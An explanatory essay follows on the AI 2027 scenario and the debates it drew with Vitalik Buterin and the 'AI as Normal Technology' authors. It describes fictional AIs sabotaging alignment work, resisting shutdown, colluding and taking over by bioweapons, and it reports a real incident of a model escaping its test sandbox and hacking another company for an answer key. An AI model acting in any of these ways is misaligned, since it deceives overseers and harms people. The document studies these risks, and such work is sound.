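# How the AI 2027 authors answered Vitalik Buterin and the "AI as Normal Technology" view

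## What did AI 2027 claim, and who challenged it?

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that Kokotajlo leads, published it in April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings, and in one of them an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Most critics disputed the dates. Others disputed the scenario's assumptions about how quickly people would put powerful AI to use and whether anyone could defend themselves against it.

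### The story

The leading company is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. It prioritizes building AIs that are good at AI research, because they help develop the next AI faster. Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50 percent in early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of the leading American model, and the theft keeps China's top AI company, DeepCent, only a few months behind.

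By autumn 2027 OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, which is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones the company tried to train into it. AI 2027 attributes this to training that mostly rewarded success at tasks and, outside a narrow, checkable domain, could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4's goals come to include continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. OpenBrain's safety team finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the system had been quietly sabotaging the work. But this evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind, so a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

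That vote begins the race ending. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes the most trusted adviser in Washington. The authors deliberately gave it no power to persuade irresistibly, so it relies on ordinary lobbying, which it does extremely well. By 2028 the American and Chinese AIs are each urging their own side to build weapons and robot factories. In 2029 they broker a peace, under which a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 replaces them both. Consensus-1 supposedly serves both nations, but the two misaligned AIs have struck their own bargain, and it has no rival left. In mid-2030 it decides that people are an obstacle to its expansion. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

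In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model and brings in outside researchers. It then builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. People can monitor this AI's reasoning, and it obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. It makes a deal with China's weaker, misaligned AI, giving it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. Prosperity follows, and the committee holds power over humanity's future.

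At the launch, Kokotajlo bluntly predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so" in a New York Times column, which the Malaysian paper The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Alexander was more careful in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to think of the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning that the authors saw roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median, the date with half the probability on either side, had already slipped to 2028 before publication, though 2027 was still his single most likely year. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario to this effect. It is fair to hold them to the claim that the 2027 date was plausible, but not that they expected it, although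 the title and Kokotajlo's quotation make the confusion understandable. They did put the length of the takeoff near their median, estimating that it would take about a year, give or take a factor of five, to go from AIs that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AIs that beat everyone at everything.

### The critics

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, argued that the story gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though cancer is cured by 2029 in the same story. If the defenders also had some of that technology, he argued, the clean extermination of humanity in 2030 would no longer look likely. He explicitly set aside the debate over timelines.

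Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as AI 2027, though they did not write it as a reply. The essay treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. They argue that its benefits and risks come mostly from deployment, which is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, so people have time to keep AI under control. The essay did so well that they renamed their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after it. Journalists soon compared the two forecasts, as Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) did in June. By that summer the AI Futures Project had accepted the pairing, writing in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that circumstances had cast the two teams as "foils".

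### The first answers, and Amdahl's law

Earlier, in spring 2025, the project published a round-up on its Substack, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Much of it is light material such as memes, but it also includes the authors' first replies to substantive criticism. The best of that criticism came from Steve Newman, a software engineer and writer, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

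Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, a job can speed up by at most a factor of 1/*s* if a share *s* of the work cannot go faster. For example, if a job takes 100 days and 10 of those days are spent on work that nothing can speed up, doing the rest a hundred times faster cuts the total to 10.9 days. Even if the rest took no time at all, the job would still take 10 days, so the speedup is at most tenfold.

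Newman applied this to the forecast behind the scenario. The forecast first estimated how long each step to superintelligence would take with human researchers alone and no growth in computing power, then divided by the expected speed-up from AI help. The human-only times add up to well over a century. The table compares them with the scenario's dates. The last column is simple division, and its figures are rough because the dates are precise only to the month.

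| Step | Humans alone | Dates in the scenario | Forecast speed-up, start to end of step | Average speed-up the dates imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | March to August 2027 | 5× to 25× | about 8× |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | August to November 2027 | 25× to 250× | about 76× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in everything | 95 years | November to December 2027 | 250× to 2,000× | about 1,100× |

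The blog's round-up describes this as a hundred years squeezed into one "for 250x speedup". That is imprecise, since fitting a hundred years into one is a 100-fold speedup, and 250 is the multiplier at one particular milestone. Newman's objection to the forecast still applies. By Amdahl's law, a 250-fold speedup is possible only if less than 0.4 percent of the work can't be accelerated, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if less than 0.05 percent can't.

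Newman doubted that AI research is that uniform. Besides running experiments, people clean data, design evaluations and manage training runs, among other tasks, and some of these will surely be harder to automate than others. AI 2027 had anticipated this objection, arguing that if an AI picks much better experiments, progress can more than double even when the experiments take as long as ever to carry out. Newman thought this was too simple, because it treats progress as a product of two factors when there are dozens. He gave an example in the comments under his essay: if AI offers little help with ten activities out of 200, and those ten make up 1 percent of the workload, the overall speedup is capped at a hundredfold.

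Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same thread, and the project endorsed his reply in its round-up. He asked Newman to consider pure mathematics, which needs no computing power. If the thousand best mathematicians were each copied a billion times, and every copy ran a thousand times faster, progress should speed up more than a thousandfold. No slow part of the work would remain, because the copies could do whatever the humans could do. The same holds for AI research once a "superhuman AI researcher" exists, since the term means an AI that is better than the best humans at every research task, including any that would otherwise be the bottleneck.

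Greenblatt took the limit on computing power seriously, because experiments need chips and thinking faster does not provide more of them. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company probably gets about ten times as much out of a given amount of computing power as the median employee, so an AI that was above the best employee by twice that gap would get a hundred times as much as the best employee. He admitted that this extrapolates far beyond the human range, and his only support was that he saw no sign of diminishing returns within that range.

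Newman conceded the main point in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He wrote that he had read "AI researcher" as a job title when the authors meant everything that goes into making better models, and he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But if the definition of a milestone rules out bottlenecks, AI must be able to do every hard-to-automate task before it reaches that milestone, and Newman thought he might now need to raise his estimate of how long that would take. Greenblatt suggested that their real disagreement was over the human-only times, and Newman agreed. Newman also still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, given fixed supplies of chips, data and human experts, though he allowed that this might be a failure of his intuition.

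The reply to Newman is logically sound, but it makes the argument depend more on the human-only times, which are based on judgement. Lifland conceded this about one assumption, that an AI superb at AI research would need little more to become superb at everything. He wrote that the team had not justified it thoroughly "because we didn't get around to it".

### Money, rivals and wagers

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, challenged the scenario on economic grounds. He expects AI progress to slow itself down as start-ups become corporate service providers, serving customers takes computing power away from research, and the public pushes back. He anticipated the AI 2027 authors' answer that the decisive work in their scenario happens in private before any broad deployment, and replied that laboratories must deploy widely and successfully or lose investment. The authors responded that the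 intelligence explosion takes only about a year, and that private demonstrations can keep investors happy for that long. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $30 billion that had never made a product. That is a decent answer for a single year, but the scenario more or less grants Leicht's premise for the years before it, since OpenBrain sells its models to the public and takes in $35 billion in 2026.

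Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, liked the scenario but doubted, among other things, that one company would have such a clear lead. The authors answered that most industries have a leader, and that during an intelligence explosion a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. They have since partly conceded the point. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead, and describes a new scenario in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only one month behind. The number of rivals also matters for Buterin's argument, which depends on someone other than the leading AI being able to build defences.

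Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why Agent-4 doesn't resist in the slowdown ending when its overseers catch it and lock its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but mediocre at office politics, or that the overseers might act before Agent-4 noticed. He added that readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

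The authors had also invited sceptics to bet against them, and the round-up confirmed two wagers. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman-coder milestone by the end of 2028. A year later, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put his own median for a similar milestone at mid-2028, before that deadline, and Lifland's at mid-2030, after it. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would prove less accurate, as of April 2028, than "What 2026 Looks Like", the forecast Kokotajlo had published in 2021. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and collects $100 if he wins, so the bet is worth taking for the project if its chance of winning is above about 11 percent. The round-up's writer thought that even these odds favoured Kulveit. More offers came in, but most depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and the team did not want to make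 the same bet repeatedly.

### Who answered whom, and where

The exchanges took place on several sites, in this order:

- April 2025: the AI Futures Project publishes the scenario on its own website, and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute publishes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.
- Spring 2025: Newman and Greenblatt argue on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and the project posts its round-up on Substack.
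- 10 July 2025: Buterin posts his critique on his personal website.
- 11 July 2025: Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, copies Buterin's text to LessWrong so that he can mark it up with comments.
- Summer 2025: the project answers Narayanan and Kapoor on Substack, after Kokotajlo had debated each of them and Lifland had debated Kapoor.
- Later in 2025: members of both camps publish a joint statement.

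Those LessWrong comments seem to be the only reply to Buterin; the project does not appear to have published an essay about him on its blog. The comments are quick remarks on single passages, sometimes only a line long, and Kokotajlo went on to argue with other commenters under several of them.

Alexander's part was smaller than many readers assumed. He had joined as a part-time volunteer to help with writing and publicity, and at the launch he disclaimed credit for the forecast. In December 2025, in *Open Thread 412* on his own blog, he stressed that the AI Futures Project did not employ him and that he had only rewritten some of its drafts. He also said he would stop writing for its blog for public relations reasons, since he was "more of a loose cannon" than the team, but that he still agreed with its forecasts apart from some slight disagreements. He contributed some writing to the project's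 next large piece of work in 2026, but he and the team agreed not to list him as an author, according to his account in *Introducing Plan A*.

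## Could defensive technology stop a misaligned superintelligence?

Buterin disputes the last part of the race ending, in which Consensus-1 attacks and nobody manages to stop it. In *My response to AI 2027*, he accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence exists by then, and asks what everyone else could have built in a world advanced enough to cure aging. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. This argument applies what he calls d/acc, the idea that people should speed up the development of technologies that make them harder to attack.

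### Disease

Buterin starts with defenses already in development. Filters, ventilation and UVC (a germ-killing ultraviolet light) clean the air in buildings. With passive tests, people could learn within hours that they are infected. New ways to strengthen the immune system could be safer, more general and easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines. He suggests that better air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate quarantine threefold, and a crude immune boost by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, within his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

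Measles is a demanding test. Epidemiologists commonly put its basic reproduction number, R0, at 12 to 18, meaning that one case infects 12 to 18 other people where nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Dividing R0 by the reduction in transmission gives the new average:

| Reduction in transmission | New infections per case if R0 is 12 | New infections per case if R0 is 18 |
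|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

So an 18-fold reduction is barely enough to stop measles. It works across the usual range except at the very top, where each case still causes one new case on average. A tenfold reduction isn't enough anywhere in the range. Vaccination makes measles easier to stop in practice, but nobody would start out immune to a new pathogen.

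The multiplication also assumes that the three measures work independently and that everyone adopts them. If quarantine mostly prevents infections in offices and schools, and filters have already prevented most of those, the two together achieve less than a twelvefold reduction. Partial adoption weakens the result even more. If each measure covers only 80 percent of transmission, filtering leaves 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of the original transmission instead of 0.25. The same calculation for the other two measures lowers the combined reduction from 18-fold to about 7.3-fold, which may be too little for a disease that spreads as easily as measles. Buterin offered his figures as rough guesses and thinks much better ones are possible, so it would be unfair to hold him to 18. But the argument does need almost everyone to take part. It helps that filters and sensors work without anyone in the building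 having to remember to do anything.

To detect infections that cause no symptoms, Buterin proposes constantly sequencing genetic material from the environment, which could catch viruses that nobody has seen before. PCR, the standard Covid test, can't do this because it only amplifies known sequences. With enough monitoring of this kind, he doubts that a symptomless pathogen could reach the whole world undetected. Given the scenario's technology, he expects people in 2030 to wear a device that prints and injects protection against a new infection on the spot. He admits that his biological defences don't cover mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that either could deliver a sudden, clean victory.

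Buterin's argument needs only a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail, which might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose. He doesn't claim that people would come through such a war unscathed. To illustrate the deterrence with a toy example, suppose the AI's current position is worth 80 percent as much to it as total victory, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. Then it should attack only if it is more than 80 percent sure of success.

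### Hacking and persuasion

Filters and sensors are useless if the AI controls the people who run them or can simply switch them off. Buterin therefore sets three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they aren't all puppets of Consensus-1.
2. Consensus-1 can't immediately hack every country's or city's defences.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

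Buterin thinks the first could turn out well or badly, depending on whether governments choose local and open-source systems or all buy from one contractor, such as the American firm Palantir. He discusses the other two at greater length because pessimists tend to treat them as hopeless.

Buterin believes the "endgame" in hacking strongly favours defenders. An attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find lots of bugs at first. But if everyone has such tools, developers can run them on every change to their code and fix the problems before release. Buterin expects some flaws to survive where it is hard to determine what the programmer wanted, and in software where security matters little, because companies will spend the savings on writing more code. He doesn't think either exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent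 copies can't secure even those systems, AI 2027 probably overestimates superintelligence.

His evidence for the trend is thin. It is a line through bug rates per thousand lines of code, from a survey that an AI research tool compiled for him. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in cybersecurity.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, discusses an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Developers could use an equally capable model to check new code before releasing it, so the incident doesn't refute a claim about the endgame. But in the meantime, they would also have to find and fix the flaws in all the software already in use before an attacker found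 them.

Buterin wants to counter persuasion with a more fragmented internet and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device, is loyal to the owner and checks what other people and AIs tell them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans for suspicious links and rumours. Anyone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that is only slightly less intelligent. He admits that universal adoption is unlikely on the scenario's schedule, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

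Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner against building superintelligence, doubted that defensive AI would keep pace. He had not yet read the post when he commented under Kokotajlo's copy of it, asking where to find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis and why nobody had built it beforehand. Even a technically easy defence can arrive late if nobody has enough reason to build it in time.

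### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare quickly enough. His main objection is that the scenario contains no such rival. In the race ending, nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain's AIs are misaligned, and so are DeepCent's, because DeepCent has raced just as hard. American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese AI adviser anyway, and he doesn't think they should. The wearable device has the same problem. If only the misaligned AIs and their derivatives can develop it, they will sabotage it wherever it would interfere with their plans.

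Kokotajlo gives the same answer to the charge that defences stand still while everything else improves. He imagines the leading companies and their AIs absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028. Technology then advances enormously, but AIs from two power centres develop nearly all of it, and the rest of the world has no say once those two make a deal. The answer is coherent, but he calls it his "headcanon" and says that, as far as he recalls, the scenario doesn't specify it either way. So Buterin had found a gap in the published story, even if the authors had a way to fill it.

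Kokotajlo fears that a friendly rival six months behind would be too far back, because the leading AI could think of a strategy that the defenders had missed or undermine their preparations. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the intelligence explosion. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. In the scenario that the project described in 2026, two American rivals are a month behind OpenBrain, which is close enough to meet his condition, but none of the three companies necessarily has an aligned AI.

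Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeover risks, thought a six-month delay seemed fine because rolling out physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would each take years. If he is right, Buterin's argument is a reason to oppose merging the AI companies into one project, and to be more hopeful about a world where only one company solves alignment. The disagreement is largely about how quickly a lead in intelligence becomes a lead in factories and weapons.

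Kokotajlo also distinguishes between surviving an attack and winning a war. He agrees that Buterin's preconditions might prevent instant annihilation, but says a France with an unhackable power grid would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden, another AI safety researcher, replied that the first precondition is supposed to deal with this, since different companies' AIs might run different parts of the American military. Kokotajlo answered that the US could arm itself that way but won't, because it would lose time against China, its leaders would already have decided that OpenBrain's AIs were aligned, and those AIs would be steering policy away from it. If he is right, this weakens Buterin's deterrent too, because an AI that expects to win the war anyway can risk a failed first strike.

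### Would the AIs withhold defences, or collude?

Davidson wondered whether a misaligned AI, if OpenBrain's staff asked it for defensive technology, could hold back without revealing its misalignment. As a test, he proposed asking Agent-1 for the 50 most promising ideas and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that Agent-1 left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. He thought OpenBrain was unlikely to put in this much effort and wasn't sure how much it would help. The test would presumably work best early on, while human experts can still think of things that the AI should have thought of.

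Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. He argued that if its leaders really cared about preventing concentrated power, they would be pioneering better corporate governance and lobbying to make it mandatory. Few people find it suspicious that they don't, he said, because there is no consensus that they should. In the same way, a misaligned AI could conspicuously fund many defensive projects but none that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that it was evil, but they could not persuade enough of the others.

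Finnveden thought this analogy underestimated the employees. A few nonprofits can't force OpenAI to change, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and OpenBrain's power over its own AIs looks more like theirs. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AIs. He had been imagining that the leaders trusted them and only a few junior employees were suspicious. Lifland added that people might not need to build an aligned AI if they could learn to tell whether an existing one is aligned. The AIs would have to keep that method hidden. He thought a superintelligence could probably do so, but that the need to hide it might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat above human level.

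Having more AI companies wouldn't necessarily help. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, noted that even hundreds of top companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might all go wrong in similar ways. If there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, Finnveden expects them to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gain.

Davidson asked why the AIs wouldn't make a deal with people instead. A single defector could inform on all the others. People can offer rewards through courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding, whereas an AI planning a coup is by definition lying and breaking the law, so other AIs have reason to doubt its promises. A modest reward might also be enough if the AI values each additional resource less than the last. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably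 prevent a takeover. Even assuming that the offer would work, he put the chance that people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources to AIs that want one below 50 percent. He added that once AIs reach some level of ability, people would probably be unable to judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, and that people might well not. But he thought the evidence against a plotting AI could be simple enough for anyone to understand, for example if the AI had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. Neither completely convinced the other. Finnveden's position seems stronger for AIs far beyond human level, and Davidson's for the period just before AIs reach that level, when people can still check some of what an AI informer tells them.

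### Where they agree, and the unwritten scenario

The two sides are closer on policy than this argument might suggest. Buterin wants to slow down the development of superintelligence, ideally through a treaty covering the most advanced hardware, with no military exemption. He supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies. He also wants capable AI to be widely available, because he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead. For the same reason, he distrusts hostility to open-source AI and the idea that a well-meaning American company should race to beat China. But he doesn't want to speed up frontier AI just because someone does it openly.

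Kokotajlo wrote that he might disagree with only one item on Buterin's list. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves, meaning that society should make itself hard to harm instead of relying on surveillance to catch every threat. Kokotajlo would prefer that too where feasible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AIs at any time simply have to be aligned.

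He also agreed that hostility to open source carries risks, that building up a single AI hegemon is not the only way forward, and that longer timelines leave more room for defence. His gut feeling is that events would be much messier than the scenario, which the team kept simple partly to save words, and he could imagine a drawn-out war instead of a clean strike. But he still thinks the situation is grim once a government trusts a deceptive superintelligence.

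Finally, Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of about three to five pages. It would run until around 2035 and cover the defensive work people could begin now, where the story departs from AI 2027, and how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the personal advisers. He thought nobody could build them before 2028, when OpenBrain and its AIs might already be undermining anyone who tried.

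Buterin does not appear to have taken up the challenge, though he has kept defending d/acc, including in a debate with the technologist Guillaume Verdon that the investment firm a16z posted as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). A reader, shanzson, wrote a "Vitalik-inspired version" in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. It is a pity that Buterin hasn't written his own, because a dated story would show whether the defences arrive before the companies merge.

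### Plan A

Kokotajlo wants international coordination instead of a hegemon, and he thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. Noah Weinberger, a politics student, objected in a reply to his comment that any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto a binding treaty. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), avoids the veto problem with a deal between the US and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Each country regulates its own companies and lets others verify what they are doing.

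This "Plan A" includes some of what Buterin asked for. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan should "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier", helped by the publication of AI research. In the plan, America also spends a small part of its new wealth on defensive acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026). Mowshowitz also reports Davidson's worry that chips would pile up during the slowdown and make any later race even faster. The plan addresses this by having the two countries destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapses.

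The plan doesn't rely on the AIs being aligned from the start. In Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, they work in sealed data centres while AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Finnveden worries that the watchers might still collude. The authors respond that AI development should pause at roughly the level of top human experts until the alignment problem is solved, and Alexander accepts that none of these safeguards would contain a true superintelligence.

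## Why did the AI 2027 authors reject the "normal technology" view?

Buterin accepted superintelligence for the sake of argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that before a new AI method can affect the world, somebody has to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. They expect this to take decades.

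The AI Futures Project replied that summer in "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". The authors started writing it in July 2025, two days after Grok, the chatbot on X, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Narayanan and Kapoor, who attribute the post to Scott Alexander, responded on 9 September with a guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

The post disputes six claims, most of them because of one underlying disagreement. The authors expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and then to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. They admit that their strongest response is therefore everything else they have written. Their more interesting objections would hold up even without that forecast.

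### How fast does AI spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as criminal risk scores. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this to safety concerns, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

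"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that headline figures exaggerate adoption in less dangerous work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. The paper compares this to electricity, whose productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to show up after Edison's first central power station because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

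The project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users set the pace. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, install it and train its staff, but any doctor can open ChatGPT. The two sides chose very different numbers to make their case:

| Who | Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 76% | Using ChatGPT for clinical decisions | AI Futures Project |
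| Legal professionals | 19% to 79% in a year | Using AI | AI Futures Project |
| Government employees | 51% | Using AI daily or several times a week | AI Futures Project |
| Doctors | 11% in 2023, about 12% in 2024 | Asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | AI as Normal Technology |
| ChatGPT users | Under 1% | Using "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release | AI as Normal Technology |

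The 76 and 79 percent figures count anyone who uses AI for the purpose, however rarely. The government figure counts frequent use, but it doesn't separate people who made decisions with AI from people who tidied up their emails. The two figures for doctors come from surveys that asked different questions, and the gap between them shows how much the wording affects the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give a hundred million people a new capability overnight, but they still need time to find good uses for it.

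The project doesn't think hours are the right measure either. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a White House aide could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. (Several news outlets had reported that this might have happened, and the government denied it.)

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the economy as a whole, since none of the project's figures shows organizations reorganizing around AI. But AI 2027 mostly depends on fast adoption by just three groups: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies already use their own models, with little regulation to slow them down. The US Defense Department had just signed $800 million in contracts with four of them, a step the scenario had placed in late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address this point. The project's argument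 is weaker for factories, because the race ending also requires a lot of robots and the project concedes that factories face more barriers.

Narayanan updated the case in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a July conference keynote. He said that the slowest stage, in which organizations restructure themselves, had not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI agents early. His team had also found that, in models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent that scores 70 percent might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them, and only the first kind is much use for automation. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology,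 2026) still called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring. Yet Narayanan also told his audience that AI researchers were among the first to have to adapt, and AI research is where the AI 2027 authors expect fast adoption to matter most.

### Speed limits and self-improvement

To explain why progress in the real world is slow, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast chess with driving. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle more realistic roads, and driving on those roads produced better data. But this took over two decades, because nobody could safely test a bad version in traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people.

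The project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. So the delay must come from AI's poor data efficiency, meaning it needs far more examples than people do. The authors see no reason for this to last, or for AI to stop improving once it learns as efficiently as a human. They apply the same reasoning to social science. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a more data-efficient AI might learn a lot from them.

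This is a good answer about learning, but the twenty hours may be misleading, because evolution may have given people much of the skill in advance. A reader who supported the project's overall argument commented that people learning to ride a motorcycle push the handlebars the "wrong" way to take a corner, without being taught and often without believing that they do it.

The answer also leaves out testing. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a car covers *n* miles without a fatal crash, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95 percent confident only that its fatal crash rate is below 3/*n* per mile. A new system would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers, however quickly it learned to drive. Medicine has the same problem. Narayanan noted in his keynote that clinical trials often take 10 to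 15 years and thousands of patients, and a smarter AI can't simply skip them.

Recursive self-improvement is central to AI 2027's case, but Narayanan and Kapoor gave it only a few paragraphs. They wrote that AI researchers tend to herd around popular ideas, and that AI would probably take over AI research gradually, without a single moment of breakthrough. The AI 2027 authors agreed that there would be no such moment. Their forecasts contain very steep curves but no sudden jumps, and they compared the curves to Mount Everest, whose face is also continuous, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

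In AI as Normal Technology's September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they had not written more about AI self-improvement. They think the main limits on AI are external (regulations, institutions and the need for real-world data), so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement.

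By July 2026 this caveat had moved into the main argument. Narayanan told the conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, for example through recursive self-improvement. He wasn't very worried about it. Recursive self-improvement could mean a program that automatically tunes a model's settings, which has existed for years, or one that replaces hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He also denied that it would automatically lead to humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. Still, this is a real concession, because the AI 2027 authors expect the development he treats as an exception.

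His team has tried to measure how close it is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. In August, AI as Normal Technology added that computing power or the need for real-world data could slow progress even if agents overcame this weakness. This resembles Newman's argument from Amdahl's law. Two papers are a small sample, and a result from mid-2026 gives little evidence of how long the weakness will last.

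### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's most concrete prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers win at chess because they calculate so fast, but elections depend partly on chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think good forecasters, especially in teams with simple software, are already near the limit of what anyone can predict.

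The AI 2027 authors asked why forecasting ability should reach its limit at the current human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock found "superforecasters" who beat them, and later teams with better tools beat the superforecasters. At each stage, people could have declared that the limit had been reached. However, the authors admit in a footnote that scientists understand forecasting so poorly that the limit could be exactly where people are now. They also mock the claim that "superintelligence" is meaningless because intelligence has no single scale, replying that size has no single scale either, but a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person.

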